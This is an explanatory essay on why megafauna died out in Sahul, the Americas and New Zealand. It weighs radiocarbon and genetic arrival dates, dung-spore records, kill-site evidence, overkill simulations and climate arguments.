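The people who first crossed the sea to Australia and New Guinea met giant animals but, as far as anyone knows, no other humans. Sea levels were lower then, so Australia, New Guinea and Tasmania formed a single continent called Sahul. Its animals included *Diprotodon*, a wombat-like marsupial of almost three tonnes, and *Genyornis*, a flightless bird several times heavier than an emu. Its predators included marsupials and giant monitor lizards. According to *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny*, Australia lost nearly 90% of its land species over 44 kilograms, the worst loss of any landmass.

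Johnson, Alroy and colleagues (2016), in *What caused extinction of the pleistocene megafauna of sahul?*, call the arrival of people in Sahul the first time that modern humans reached a large landmass with no other hominins on it. (Some geneticists think the ancestors of today's inhabitants may have interbred with Denisovan-like people within Sahul, but no one has found remains of such people there.) The timing should also make it easier to separate the effect of people from that of the climate. People reached the Americas as the last ice age was ending, when the changes in climate that let them in were also changing the animals' habitats. They reached Sahul tens of thousands of years earlier, in the middle of the ice age. Unfortunately, both people's arrival in Sahul and the extinctions there lie near the limit of radiocarbon dating.

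### When people arrived

The earliest widely discussed site is Madjedbebe, a rock shelter in northern Australia. Clarkson, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Human occupation of northern Australia by 65,000 years ago*, used luminescence to date its first occupation and found grinding stones, ground ochre and hatchet heads with ground edges. They fitted some broken artefacts back together, which they took as evidence that the layers had stayed in order.

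Allen and O'Connell (2025), in *Recent DNA Studies Question a 65 kya Arrival of Humans in Sahul*, argue that 65,000 years ago is too early for the ancestors of Indigenous Australians to have arrived. All living non-Africans carry DNA from interbreeding with Neanderthals that began no earlier than about 50,500 years ago, so people carrying that DNA could not have reached Sahul before then. Live Science's *Neanderthal DNA may refute 65,000-year-old date for human occupation in Australia* reports that other experts don't think the genetic models can yet rule out the archaeological evidence.

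A few months later, *Genomic evidence supports the “long chronology” for the peopling of Sahul* put the arrival at about 60,000 years ago, based on 2,456 mitochondrial genomes. One lineage, which people in Sahul share with groups in the Philippines, began to branch 63,000 to 60,000 years ago. According to the paper, this makes a much earlier arrival very unlikely. Another lineage, found almost only in Australia, began to branch 57,000 to 51,000 years ago. If it branched inside Australia, people were there before the Neanderthal limit. But it could also have branched before people reached Australia, with several related lineages then arriving together.

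These dates depend on how fast mitochondrial DNA mutates. The paper's preferred rate corrects for natural selection removing harmful mutations. The main alternative, calculated from the DNA of 12 radiocarbon-dated ancient people, ten of them European, gives an arrival closer to 50,000 years ago if the population grew quickly. The paper rejects this rate on the grounds that the sample is unbalanced, that none of the 12 is more than about 40,000 years old, and that the result conflicts with early archaeological dates. Because of that last reason, its support for those dates is not fully independent. Even this paper treats the 65,000-year date for Madjedbebe as doubtful, citing signs that artefacts there had moved down through the sediment, and gives 60,000 to 53,000 years as the likely age.

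The Neanderthal argument applies only to the ancestors of living people. An earlier group could have reached Madjedbebe and died out, as the Ranis people did in Europe. If that group was large enough, its hunting could have affected the megafauna even though it left no living descendants. The genetic limit therefore can't establish when hunting began.

Researchers disagree much less about when people became widespread. Johnson and colleagues date this to 45,000 years ago or a few thousand years earlier, although only 20 of Australia's 1,748 dated archaeological sites were at least 40,000 years old.

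### When the animals disappeared

*New ages for the last Australian megafauna* (2001) dated remains from 28 sites and inferred that the animals died out across the continent around 46,400 years ago, with a 95% range of 51,200 to 39,800 years ago. The date rules out the extreme dryness at the peak of the last ice age as the cause, since that came more than 15,000 years later, but it doesn't rule out an earlier change in climate. The date is also too imprecise to distinguish rapid hunting from a long period of human disturbance.

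Later researchers discarded unreliable dates. For example, Johnson and colleagues found about 100 published ages for *Diprotodon*, the youngest of which was only 2,000 years. The 23 that passed their quality checks were all at least 44,000 years.

Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016), in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, applied six statistical methods to 659 good fossil ages from 16 genera. They estimated that people arrived 55,600 years ago and that extinctions peaked 42,100 years ago, 13,500 years later. Much of that gap comes from the correction for missing fossils. If they had used the age of each genus's youngest fossil as its extinction date, the peak would have been 50,800 years ago and the gap under 5,000 years.

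They give a range of 7,300 to 19,000 years for the gap between human arrival and the extinctions. This range is too narrow because it uses only the middle half of the estimated extinction dates and allows an error of only about 150 years either way for the arrival date, although researchers' estimates of that date still differ by more than 10,000 years.

### Counting spores from dung

Fossils show that a species was present but are a poor guide to how many animals there were. To estimate numbers, researchers count the spores of *Sporormiella*, a fungus that grows on the dung of plant-eaters. Its spores wash or blow into lakes and the sea, where they settle in layers with pollen. More animals produce more dung and therefore more spores. Researchers usually express the count as a percentage of the pollen, so it can also fall when plants produce more pollen. Counting how many spores settle each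 year avoids this problem but requires a good estimate of how fast the sediment built up.

At Lynch's Crater in northeastern Queensland, spore counts showed no trend from 130,000 years ago until they fell steeply around 41,000 years ago. Charcoal increased soon afterwards, and eucalypt-type forest gradually replaced mixed vegetation that included rainforest. This order of events suggests that uneaten plants became fuel for fires, and it counts against the idea that people eliminated the animals by burning their habitat. So does the diet of the giant kangaroo *Procoptodon goliah*, which ate saltbush, a plant that burns poorly and is still widespread.

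van der Kaars, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction*, studied a seabed core from about 100 kilometres off southwestern Australia. Spores fell from 9.7% of the pollen count 45,000 years ago to 2% by 43,100 years ago. With about 230 pollen grains in an average sample, that is a drop from roughly 22 spores to five, which is small in absolute terms but too large to be a likely counting error. Spores had stayed abundant through a very dry period 150,000 to 130,000 years ago and through a major change in vegetation 70,000 years ago.

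Hocknull, Lewis and colleagues (2020) object in *Extinction of eastern Sahul megafauna coincides with sustained environmental deterioration* that no one has clearly linked the fungus to Australia's extinct animals, and that many other things affect whether spores spread and survive. The spores also can't show which species declined, or whether the last animals survived for another few thousand years. They are better evidence of a large decline in large herbivores than of the extinction of any species.

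### Burnt eggs

Burnt eggshell is the best evidence that people exploited one of the extinct animals, the bird *Genyornis*. More than 200 sites across the dry interior have *Genyornis* shell with burn marks that suggest cooking. Johnson and colleagues date the marks to between 54,000 and 47,000 years ago, while the bird was disappearing. Similar marks appear on emu eggshell at the same time and continue afterwards, so natural fires are an unlikely explanation. If the oldest of these dates is right, people were in the interior several thousand years before the limit that Allen and O'Connell propose, but dates this old can easily be wrong by that much.

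In 2016 Gerald Grellet-Tinner and colleagues argued that the eggs were too small for a bird as heavy as *Genyornis* and attributed them to *Progura*, an extinct giant relative of the malleefowl. Hocknull and colleagues also listed the shell under *Progura*. In 2022 Beatrice Demarchi and colleagues compared proteins preserved in the shell with those of living birds and found that the bird that laid the eggs did not belong to the malleefowl's family, which makes *Genyornis* the much more likely candidate. Either way, people were cooking the eggs of a large extinct bird, but the identification affects which bird's extinction the shells date and how well they measure its numbers. Relative to emu shell, the disputed shell became more common between about 65,000 and 50,000 years ago and then vanished, which does not look like a long decline.

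### Late survivors

Hocknull and colleagues excavated four sites at South Walker Creek in Queensland and found at least 13 extinct species, including a kangaroo that weighed about 274 kilograms. They put the youngest site at 40,100 years old, give or take 1,700, by combining 19 dates on sediment with five on teeth. The dates on teeth alone averaged about 32,500 years.

They argue that this refutes an extinction peak 42,100 years ago. The site does show that some earlier estimates were wrong, such as the estimate by Saltré and colleagues that *Palorchestes*, a marsupial with a trunk-like snout, disappeared more than 50,000 years ago. But some species could have outlived a peak, and the same model had extinctions continuing until 35,000 years ago. The range for the Queensland date also includes 42,100 years ago if we double the margin of error to cover about 95% of the uncertainty.

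Claims of later survival are less secure. At the Willandra Lakes in New South Wales, a specimen of *Zygomaturus*, a relative of *Diprotodon*, may be 33,000 to 36,000 years old, but Hocknull and colleagues call the date equivocal. They found no reliably dated megafauna from New Guinea between 57,000 and 29,000 years ago. In 2022 Gavin Prideaux and colleagues argued that large marsupials survived at Nombe rock shelter, in the New Guinea highlands, until less than 30,000 years ago. *Late survival of megafauna refuted for Cloggs Cave* (David, Arnold and Delannoy, 2021) re-examined a site in southeastern Australia and refuted another late claim. If the Nombe claim is right, some megafauna lived alongside people for 20,000 years or more, at least in rugged country where few people hunted.

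### The missing kill sites

Archaeologists have found almost no sign that people butchered these animals. Archer, Mooney and colleagues, in *Reply to Brook et al*, say there is no empirical evidence for overkill in Sahul, and Field, Wroe and colleagues (2013), in *Looking for the archaeological signature in Australian Megafaunal extinctions*, complain that some researchers treat human responsibility as settled. The evidence weakened slightly in 2025, when Michael Archer and colleagues re-examined a cut kangaroo bone from Mammoth Cave in Western Australia, once a rare candidate for butchery, and found that someone had cut it after it had dried and cracked. At Warratyi rock shelter in the interior, *Diprotodon* bone and *Genyornis* eggshell lay among human artefacts in layers 49,000 to 46,000 years old, which is suggestive but does not make the shelter a kill site.

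Defenders of overkill reply that kill sites should be extremely rare. The Conversation's *Hunting or climate change* explains that evidence of killing should be abundant in New Zealand, where the extinctions are recent, but rare in North America and almost absent in Australia, which is the pattern we find. Even if each of the 20 oldest Australian sites had a one in ten chance of preserving a recognisable kill, the chance of finding none would be 0.9²⁰, or 12%. At one in 20, it would be 36%, so finding none is weak evidence against overkill. But we would also expect to find none if people had never hunted these animals, so the absence of kill sites can't count in favour of overkill either.

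Barry Brook and Chris Johnson showed in 2006 that people could have exterminated *Diprotodon* without much hunting. In their model, people killed mainly young animals, which were easier to catch. Because *Diprotodon* bred slowly, one or two kills a year for every ten people were enough to eliminate the species within centuries. Their paper, *Selective hunting of juveniles as a cause of the imperceptible overkill*, reports that this held even when hunting became less efficient as the animals grew scarce and when the survivors bred more successfully.

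As in the hunting calculation in the first section, a slow-breeding population shrinks once hunters kill slightly more animals than it can replace. If each female would otherwise raise an average of 1.1 daughters that survive to breed, killing a tenth of those daughters cuts the average to 0.99, which is too few to replace the mothers. Hunting at this rate would not require specialised weapons or leave piles of bones.

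The paper also says that people living through the decline would hardly have noticed it. The spores off southwestern Australia fell by almost 80% in 1,900 years. If they fell at a constant percentage rate and animal numbers followed the same course, there would have been only about 2.5% fewer animals after 30 years. But the samples are about 700 years apart, so most of the fall could have happened within a few lifetimes.

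Brook and Johnson showed that light hunting could have been enough to cause extinction, but not that this happened. Their model covers one species, and its result depends on people continuing to find young animals throughout a very large range.

### The case for climate

Supporters of a climate explanation have argued that Australia's climate grew drier and more variable over the last 450,000 years, and that species disappeared one by one, many before people arrived. *Lack of chronological support for stepwise prehuman extinctions of Australian megafauna* argues that this sequence of extinctions relies on a biased selection of data. Johnson and colleagues used an Antarctic ice core to test the claim that the climate became more variable. After allowing for the core's finer detail in recent periods, which can make recent climate look more variable, they found little sign of a trend.

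Hocknull and colleagues link the extinctions to the timing of drying in each region. Drying began about 48,000 years ago around Lake Eyre in the interior, 45,000 years ago in the Murray-Darling basin to its southeast, and 40,000 years ago at South Walker Creek. The youngest reliably dated megafauna in each basin come from around the start of the drying or just before it. If people had caused the extinctions as they spread from the northwest, the north and the coasts should have lost their animals first, but the interior apparently lost them first.

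A single wave of rapid hunting does not easily explain this. But the sequence relies on very few sites in each region, and one new fossil could change the order, as South Walker Creek did. The drying may also not have been unusual. Saltré and colleagues compared the extinctions with six measures of climate, allowed for delayed effects, and found no correlation. All 16 genera had survived more extreme dryness between 100,000 and 80,000 years ago. With so few genera, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, but their survival through earlier dry periods is harder to dismiss.

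Dry climate and the presence of people together may explain the extinctions better than either alone. In caves in southern Australia, the remains of large species became scarcer in dry periods before people arrived, then became more common again. People who gathered at the last waterholes could have prevented a later recovery, much as *Homo sapiens* may have kept Neanderthal populations from recovering.

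*Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* gives this some support. It found that people and megafauna overlapped in about 81% of the southeast, and that the spread of people, together with rainfall and fresh water, best explained the direction in which extinctions spread there. Neither people nor climate explained the timing there. In the other 19%, including Tasmania, the animals seem to have disappeared before people arrived, and climate alone explained the timing. All these results come from maps that fill large gaps between dated sites, so the close fits are weaker evidence than they appear.

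### How long the lag was

The table combines five possible arrival dates with the extinction estimates from 2001 and 2016.

| Arrival, years ago | Basis | Lag to 46,400 years ago | Lag to 42,100 years ago |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65,000 | Madjedbebe, original date | 18,600 | 22,900 |
| 60,000 | Mitochondrial DNA | 13,600 | 17,900 |
| 55,600 | Statistical estimate from archaeological dates | 9,200 | 13,500 |
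| 50,000 | Limit from Neanderthal DNA | 3,600 | 7,900 |
| 47,000 | Date that van der Kaars and colleagues use for people's spread across Australia | 600 | 4,900 |

The estimated lag between human arrival and the extinctions varies by 18,000 years depending on the arrival date used, but by only about 4,000 depending on the extinction date. David and colleagues give an even wider range for the lag, from a few thousand years to 30,000.

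A lag of 20,000 years would be hard to explain under the hunting model. If 500 founders had to become 50,000 people before they seriously affected the animals, growth of 0.1% a year would have taken about 4,600 years. A lag of 20,000 years implies average growth of only 0.023% a year. The first population might have stayed small, or died out and left the continent to later arrivals, but both possibilities weaken the link between people's first landing and the extinctions.

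Measuring the lag within a single region avoids some of this uncertainty, because people may have taken thousands of years to settle the whole continent. In the southwest, people were living at Devil's Lair cave by about 48,000 years ago, and spore counts fell between 45,000 and 43,100 years ago. That gives a lag of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 years, which doesn't depend on the date of Madjedbebe. It is probably the best estimate for any part of Sahul, though people could have lived in the southwest earlier without leaving a trace. The lag for the whole continent is much less certain, and whether it is put at 5,000 or 20,000 years depends mostly on the arrival date used.

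## The Americas: the dispute over rapid overkill

The American extinctions happened around 13,000 years ago, well within the range of radiocarbon dating, so researchers can date them far more precisely than those in Sahul. North America lost some 35 genera (groups of closely related species) of mostly large mammals, including mammoths, mastodons, camels, horses and ground sloths. South America lost about 50. Despite the better dates, researchers still disagree about the cause, because people with a new kind of spear point spread across North America shortly before the climate turned abruptly colder. People may also have arrived 10,000 years earlier and lived alongside these animals all that time.

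### Martin's advancing front

*A requiem for North American overkill* (Grayson and Meltzer, 2003) traces the idea that hunters exterminated the Ice Age mammals to western Europe in the 1860s. By 1872 it was "the favorite hypothesis" there. Paul Martin, a palaeoecologist at the University of Arizona, stated it most precisely a century later, in *The Discovery of America* (1973).

Martin imagined a small group coming south from Canada and finding naive prey, animals that had evolved without human hunters and did not avoid them. With so much food, the group grew by as much as 3.4% a year, the highest rate known from history. At that rate, 100 people become 600,000 in about 260 years. Martin thought North America need not have held more people than that. The population was densest along a front some 160 kilometres deep, with 0.4 people per square kilometre, ten times the density behind it. The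 front moved 16 kilometres a year, reaching the Gulf of Mexico in 350 years and the tip of South America in about 1,000.

Martin calculated that if one person in four hunted, and each hunter killed one large animal a week, people on the front would remove about a quarter of the animals each year, faster than large mammals can breed. A front of that depth and speed would pass any one place in only ten years. Martin argued that such a brief slaughter would leave very few kill sites for archaeologists to find. Grayson and Meltzer object that this turns a lack of evidence into support for the hypothesis, which they say is a matter of faith rather than science.

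That is too harsh, because the idea of a moving front can be tested. Beck pointed out in 1996 that it implies North American animals should have disappeared first in the northwest and last in the southeast. *Test of Martin's overkill hypothesis using radiocarbon dates on extinct megafauna* (2015) checked the order on a larger scale. It put the start of the decline at 15,000 to 13,300 years ago in Alaska and its surroundings, 13,200 to 12,900 in the rest of the United States and 13,900 to 12,600 in South America. The decline seems to have started first in Alaska, as Martin would expect, but the other two ranges overlap too much to show whether a wave moved south.

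### Alroy's simulation

In 2001 John Alroy showed that extinction did not require a dense front or a rapid slaughter. He simulated people and 41 species of large herbivore in North America. He assumed that the human population grew slowly, that people put limited effort into hunting, and that they killed prey at random. Most other settings came from published values. The simulation correctly predicted the survival or extinction of 32 of the 41 species, and the median time to extinction was about 1,200 years. Alroy told UC Santa Barbara that the process was so slow that people "didn't realize it until it was too late".

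Random hunting causes much of the extinction in the model. People who can live on deer and smaller game don't starve when mammoths become scarce, so their numbers stay high and they still kill the occasional mammoth they come across. The largest species suffer most because they breed most slowly.

The simulation's score of 32 out of 41 is only slightly better than guessing that every species died. North America lost roughly 70% of its genera of large mammals, so that guess would have been right about 29 times. The simulation also came close to estimates of human population density, how much game people ate, and how long people and the extinct species overlapped. These matches are better evidence, although the last depends on when people arrived.

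Alroy's results held when he varied the settings that published data could not determine. However, Barry Brook and David Bowman showed in 2002 that models of this kind are very sensitive to how naive the prey are. The slow-breeding herd in the first section, which died out when hunters took 7% a year, would survive if the animals became wary enough to reduce the kill by a third. In 2001 Joel Berger and colleagues reported that moose mothers became much more wary after losing calves to wolves that had recently returned to the area, so a naive population could adjust within a generation. Extinction would also be much less likely if people left an area once its large game was scarce, or if their population stayed very small for thousands of years.

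### Footprints at White Sands

Martin and Alroy both assumed that people arrived shortly before the extinctions. For decades most archaeologists thought that the first Americans south of the ice sheets were the Clovis people, who made large grooved spear points between about 13,050 and 12,750 years ago. But in 2021 a team dated human footprints from an ancient lakeshore at White Sands, New Mexico, to between 23,000 and 21,000 years ago.

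The dates came from the seeds of a water plant, *Ruppia*. USGS's *Study confirms age of oldest fossil human footprints in North America* explains that aquatic plants can take up carbon dissolved in the water, which may be much older than the carbon in the air and make the seeds look too old. According to Popular Science's *Do the ancient human footprints at White Sands date back*, critics thought the footprints were more likely 15,000 or 17,000 years old. For 17,000-year-old seeds to look 22,000 years old, about 45% of their carbon would have to come from ancient sources with no carbon-14 left.

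The team then dated conifer pollen, which contains carbon from the air, and used luminescence to date the sediment. Both sets of dates agreed with those from the seeds, but the pollen dates were uncertain by more than 2,000 years. A separate group, Holliday, Windingstad and colleagues, also supported the original age in *Paleolake geochronology supports Last Glacial Maximum (LGM) age for human tracks*.

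Springer, Pigati and colleagues (2026), in *Humans experienced abrupt environmental changes at White Sands*, have since made the pollen dates about five times more precise. They used a laser to separate up to 75,000 pollen grains per sample from other organic matter, and measured how much modern carbon their procedure added. The pollen was up to 1,330 radiocarbon years younger than seeds from the same levels. The critics were therefore right that the seeds contained old carbon, but only about 15% of the seeds' carbon had to be old to produce a difference of 1,330 years. The corrected age of the footprints is 23,500 to 21,700 years.

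The team also compared a chemical record of rainfall in the sediment with temperatures recorded in Greenland ice. They calculated the ages in four ways, and the best match (a correlation of 0.40) came from assuming that the old-carbon error shrank as the lake dried up. This supports the ages only modestly, because the team preferred that version partly for its fit with the ice. Other doubts remain, since streams can wash old pollen into younger mud and sieving the excavated sediment produced no artefacts. Still, seeds, pollen and sediment have different weaknesses, so it would be quite a coincidence if all three were wrong by 5,000 years or more in the same direction.

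People left footprints in 20 separate layers or groups of layers. Mammoths or their relatives, ground sloths and large canids left tracks in the same deposits. If the dates are right, people and megafauna shared this shore for nearly 2,000 years, and most of the animals survived for almost 9,000 more.

### Monte Verde and other early sites

Monte Verde in southern Chile was for decades the strongest evidence that people had arrived before Clovis. Excavators found hearths, wooden tools and the remains of at least seven gomphotheres, extinct relatives of elephants, and dated the site to about 14,500 years ago. In *A mid-Holocene age for Monte Verde challenges the timeline of human colonization*, Surovell, Méndez and colleagues (2026) argue that people lived there no earlier than 8,200 years ago. They dated sediments exposed along a creek at the site and inferred that a layer of 11,000-year-old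 volcanic ash lies beneath the archaeological remains. On their account, the creek washed older wood and bones into a younger campsite.

Waters, Halligan and colleagues (2026), in *Geoarchaeological Assessment of the Suggested Middle Holocene Age for Monte Verde II*, reply that nobody has found this ash beneath the site. They also point out that two of the new study's luminescence dates, about 18,100 and 14,300 years ago, come from creek sands at the base of the low terrace, so the creek had cut down that far by then. Although the site contained more than 400 animal fossils, Surovell and colleagues reported none in the deposits that supposedly supplied them. Tom Dillehay, who led the original excavations, complains that the new team did a few hours of fieldwork and did not excavate.

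Semanario Local (2026) reports that both groups of critics published full papers in August. It calls the second evaluation completely independent of Dillehay's team, but the archaeologist Loren Davis had signed both groups' letters in May, so the evaluation is less independent than that. The missing source for the bones is still a serious problem for the younger date, and the older date remains more likely.

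Other sites suggest that people had arrived before Clovis even if Monte Verde is young. *New age constraints for human entry into the Americas* puts people in southern North America by 15,500 to 14,500 years ago, and perhaps by 16,000. Live Science's *Monte Verde, one of the earliest Indigenous sites in South America* lists Paisley Caves in Oregon, the Friedkin and Gault sites in Texas, and Page-Ladson in Florida, where stone tools lay with mastodon remains about 14,550 years old. According to IFLScience's *How and when did humans populate the Americas*, Surovell's group has challenged some other early North American sites, though not White Sands.

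The lag between human arrival and extinction depends heavily on which of these sites is used to date the arrival. If the collapse was under way by 12,900 years ago, the lag is about 150 years from the first Clovis points, 1,650 from Page-Ladson and 10,600 from White Sands. Alroy's figure of 1,200 years best fits an arrival shortly after Page-Ladson.

### Why the losses came so late

The simplest explanation for the long delay is that the early population was tiny. If 100 people had arrived 23,500 years ago and grown by just 0.1% a year, they would have numbered more than two million after 10,000 years. To stay below 10,000, they would have had to grow by less than 0.05% a year on average. Steady growth is therefore unlikely, and the first arrivals may have died out. Live Science's *The ancestors of today's Indigenous people arrived in the Americas* reports on a genetic review that found those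 ancestors arrived no earlier than 21,000 years ago, after the last of the White Sands footprints. The review allows for earlier migrations and warns of huge gaps in the genetic data.

DNA also provides some evidence of a later population boom. *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet* (Chatters, Potter and colleagues, 2024) describes how one lineage, which included the Clovis people, spread rapidly south of the ice sheets sometime after 14,900 to 13,900 years ago. If earlier groups were small and scattered, this expansion is a more relevant starting point for the extinctions than the first human footprints.

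New weapons could have added to the effect of larger numbers. Clovis hunters probably used their points on spears or darts, though archaeologists who have tested replicas disagree about how well they would have worked against mammoths. In South America, Luciano Prates and Iván Perez (2021) compared the dates and locations of extinct animals with those of fishtail points, which, like Clovis points, have a groove at the base. The animals declined as the points and the human population increased, and the points were common in the same regions as the hunted species. Prates and Perez conclude that hunting was the main cause of the decline, but that other factors were also necessary. However, the points are easy to recognise, so they may only show where and when people became numerous.

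Neither explanation requires a change in individual intelligence. The people at White Sands were *Homo sapiens*, like the Clovis hunters, and nothing suggests that they were less capable. A larger population with better tools would have had a collective advantage over its predecessors.

The decline may also have begun before Clovis. In 2009 Jacquelyn Gill and colleagues counted dung-fungus spores in sediment from a lake in Indiana and found that their numbers fell between about 14,800 and 13,700 years ago. If the spores track the number of animals, large herbivores were already scarce there when the first Clovis points appeared. This timing is hard to reconcile with Martin's advancing front of hunters. It fits slow losses to hunting by a small earlier human population, but it also fits a change in climate.

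### What people killed and ate

Grayson and Meltzer reviewed 76 North American sites in 2002 and accepted only 14 as good evidence that Clovis people had killed or butchered extinct animals. Twelve of these sites contained mammoths and two contained mastodons. Their 2015 update added gomphotheres, horses and camels, but about 30 extinct genera still had no accepted kill site.

Todd Surovell and Nicole Waguespack replied in 2008 that 14 elephant kills is a large number for such a short period, compared with the record from other continents. That is a good answer for mammoths, but the lack of kill sites for rarer genera is weak evidence either way, as it is in Australia. For most of the animals that died out, supporters of overkill must rely on timing and simulations.

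Chatters and colleagues found more direct evidence of diet in the only known Clovis burial, at the Anzick site in Montana. It held an 18-month-old boy who died about 12,800 years ago. They inferred what his mother ate from published measurements of carbon and nitrogen isotopes in his bones. The share of heavy nitrogen rises with each step up a food chain, including the step from a mother to a nursing child. The boy's value was 9.3 parts per thousand above the standard. The team subtracted 2 for nursing and 3.8 for the step between the mother and her food, which left 3.5. They then looked for the mixture of local animals that best matched this value and the one for carbon.

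Mammoth supplied an estimated 39% of the mother's protein, give or take 12 percentage points, when the team considered only large herbivores. The estimate fell to 35% when they included small mammals, which supplied about 4%. When they limited the analysis to four likely foods, mammoth and elk each supplied 35%. Among the other meat-eaters, her diet was closest to that of the scimitar cat, which probably specialised in young mammoths.

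The result depends on one family, an assumed correction for nursing, and only two mammoth specimens from the right time and region. Isotopes also can't distinguish hunting from scavenging. Chatters and colleagues do not treat the result as direct evidence of what caused the extinctions, though they think hunting may have contributed. Still, the result counts against the view that Clovis people lived mainly on small game and plants.

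Animal bones from a much wider area support a similar conclusion. Prates and colleagues reported in 2025 that extinct megafauna dominated the food remains in most of the 20 sites they studied from southern South America before 11,600 years ago. A 2026 study of 50 sites, led by Potter and Chatters, found that people from Alaska to South America specialised in the largest herbivores, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*. These studies probably exaggerate the share of big game, because large bones survive better and are easier to find than small ones, but they still make it difficult to argue that people rarely ate these animals.

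### The case for climate

The Younger Dryas, a return to near-glacial cold in much of the Northern Hemisphere, began about 12,900 years ago and lasted some 1,200 years. Mathew Stewart, Christopher Carleton and Huw Groucutt argued in 2021 that this cooling explains the North American losses better than human population growth does. They used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough measure of animal and human numbers, with a statistical method that allows for the uncertainty of each date. They found that animal numbers fell as temperatures fell, but showed no consistent relationship with human numbers.

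The usual reply, as in Australia, is that the same animals had survived many earlier swings in climate. Counting dates is also a poor way to detect the effect of newcomers, because the earliest campsites in Surovell's simulation from the first section were typically missing from the record for almost 500 years. Hunting could therefore begin to affect the animals while the count of human dates was still close to zero. The Indiana spores are another difficulty, because most of their decline came during a warm period, before the Younger Dryas.

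The losses in Patagonia also came during warming. In 2016 Jessica Metcalf and colleagues dated the disappearance of the large animals there to about 12,300 years ago. The animals had survived earlier warm periods and one to three thousand years of human presence, and the team concluded that the combination of people and warming eliminated them. In North America, cold may have similarly reduced herds that hunters had already thinned. The evidence fits this combined explanation better than Martin's thousand-year sweep, though researchers can't yet say how many species would have survived if people had never arrived.

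### The mammoths of Wrangel Island

Islands come closest to showing what would have happened without people. Rising seas cut Wrangel Island off from the Siberian mainland about 10,000 years ago, around the time mammoths disappeared from most of the mainland. Those on the island survived until about 4,000 years ago. Mammoths could therefore live through the end of the ice age where people were absent, although Wrangel may also have kept more suitable vegetation than most of the mainland.

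In 2024 Marianne Dehasque, Love Dalén and colleagues studied the genomes of 21 mammoths from Wrangel Island and the mainland. They inferred that the island population began with at most eight breeding animals, grew to 200 or 300 within 20 generations, and then stayed stable for about 6,000 years. The mammoths were inbred and carried many mildly harmful mutations, but the team found no sign of a slow genetic collapse before they died out. Something seems to have killed them quickly, perhaps a disease, a run of bad weather or hunters.

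An island population could die out without people. Mammoths on St Paul Island, off Alaska, disappeared about 5,600 years ago, apparently for lack of fresh water, thousands of years before anyone is known to have landed there. On Wrangel Island, the oldest known campsite is about 400 years younger than the last known mammoth. That gap is no longer than the delay in Surovell's simulation, so people could have arrived in time to kill the last mammoths. However, archaeologists have found no sign that anyone on the island hunted them.

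## New Zealand and Madagascar: a fast and a slow island extinction

New Zealand and Madagascar both lost all their largest land animals after people arrived, but at very different speeds. The moa, nine species of flightless birds that weighed between 20 and 250 kilograms, disappeared within about 200 years after people first settled New Zealand. On Madagascar, the populations of giant lemurs, elephant birds and hippos collapsed around 1,000 years ago, when people had probably lived there for at least 600 years and perhaps for several thousand. The settlers of both islands were *Homo sapiens*, so a difference in intelligence can't explain the difference in speed.

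### Dating the end of the moa

Polynesian voyagers, the ancestors of the Māori, reached New Zealand in the 13th century. *A new chronology for the Māori settlement of Aotearoa (NZ)* (Bunbury, Petchey and Bickler, 2022) used 1,558 reliable radiocarbon dates to place the first settlement of the North Island between 1250 and 1275 and that of the South Island between 1280 and 1295. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* (Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues, 2024) simulated how people could have spread through the islands. The simulations that best matched the archaeological sites began with about 500 people arriving between 1233 and 1257.

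*A high-precision chronology for the rapid extinction of New Zealand moa* (Perry, Wheeler and colleagues, 2014) gives the most precise date for the extinction. They collected 653 radiocarbon dates on moa remains and used only the 111 that were recent enough and passed their quality checks. They dated people's arrival from the droppings of Pacific rats and seeds the rats had gnawed, since the rats could only have come in people's canoes. They then corrected for the earliest and latest remains being missing from the samples. Their two main statistical methods put the extinction at about 1440 and 1445, roughly 210 years after settlement. The wider of the two 95% ranges for that interval is 141 to 346 years.

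Much of this uncertainty comes from two gnawed seeds whose dates have errors of 65 and 70 years. When the team recalculated with errors of 25 years, the settlement date moved to around 1260, which agrees with the result from the much larger sample that Bunbury and colleagues used later. If people arrived then, moa survived for another 180 to 190 years.

Moa became rare well before they died out. Bunbury and colleagues found that hunting began between 1300 and 1320 and stopped between 1400 and 1415. Perry and colleagues estimate that moa were too scarce to be worth hunting about 150 years after settlement, and that the last birds died about 50 years later. Moa disappeared from Wairau Bar, one of the earliest settlements, and from Daley's Flat, about 550 kilometres away, within about a dozen years of each other. Hunters therefore seem to have worked in many places at once, rather than advancing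 along a front as Martin imagined they did in the Americas. But only four of the 111 dates come from the North Island, so this chronology mainly covers the South Island.

A few younger dates had suggested that moa survived after 1500, but none passed the quality checks. One of them, about 300 radiocarbon years, came from a bone at Tumbledown Bay. The team could not find that bone to redate it, but two others from the site were roughly 840 and 1,840 radiocarbon years old.

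### How few hunters it took

In 2000, Richard Holdaway and Chris Jacomb simulated a population of about 79,000 moa. They assumed that people killed only adult birds, one a week for every 10 to 20 people, and found that the moa could have died out in as little as 100 years. Other archaeologists had estimated 400 to 500 years. Archaeology Magazine's *No Moa* pointed out that the simulation left out the rats and dogs that people brought with them, which would have made the extinction faster. If including these animals made the extinction faster than the dates allow, fewer people may have arrived than Holdaway and Jacomb assumed, or moa may have been hardier.

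Moa were vulnerable because they matured late and produced few young. In the 2000 simulation, a moa population without hunters grew by only about 0.5% a year, a rate at which it would take 140 years to double. Perry and colleagues used this rate in a simpler model, with 60,000 birds on land that could support 120,000. The number of birds added each year is then

0.005 × 60,000 × (1 − 60,000/120,000) = 150

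This is also the largest number that hunters could take every year without eventually eliminating the moa. At the kill rates from the 2000 simulation, 100 people would have taken 260 to 520 birds a year, so the first settlers could have started the decline almost immediately. In the newer model, five kills per person per year and human population growth of 1% a year eliminate the moa within about 190 years, even with twice as many moa at the start. The real number of moa is very uncertain, with a 95% range of about 9,000 to 167,000.

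As well as killing adults, people ate the eggs and caught males while they sat on their nests. In some species, females may have outnumbered males by as much as three to one, so each male killed would have reduced breeding more than one would expect from the number of birds killed.

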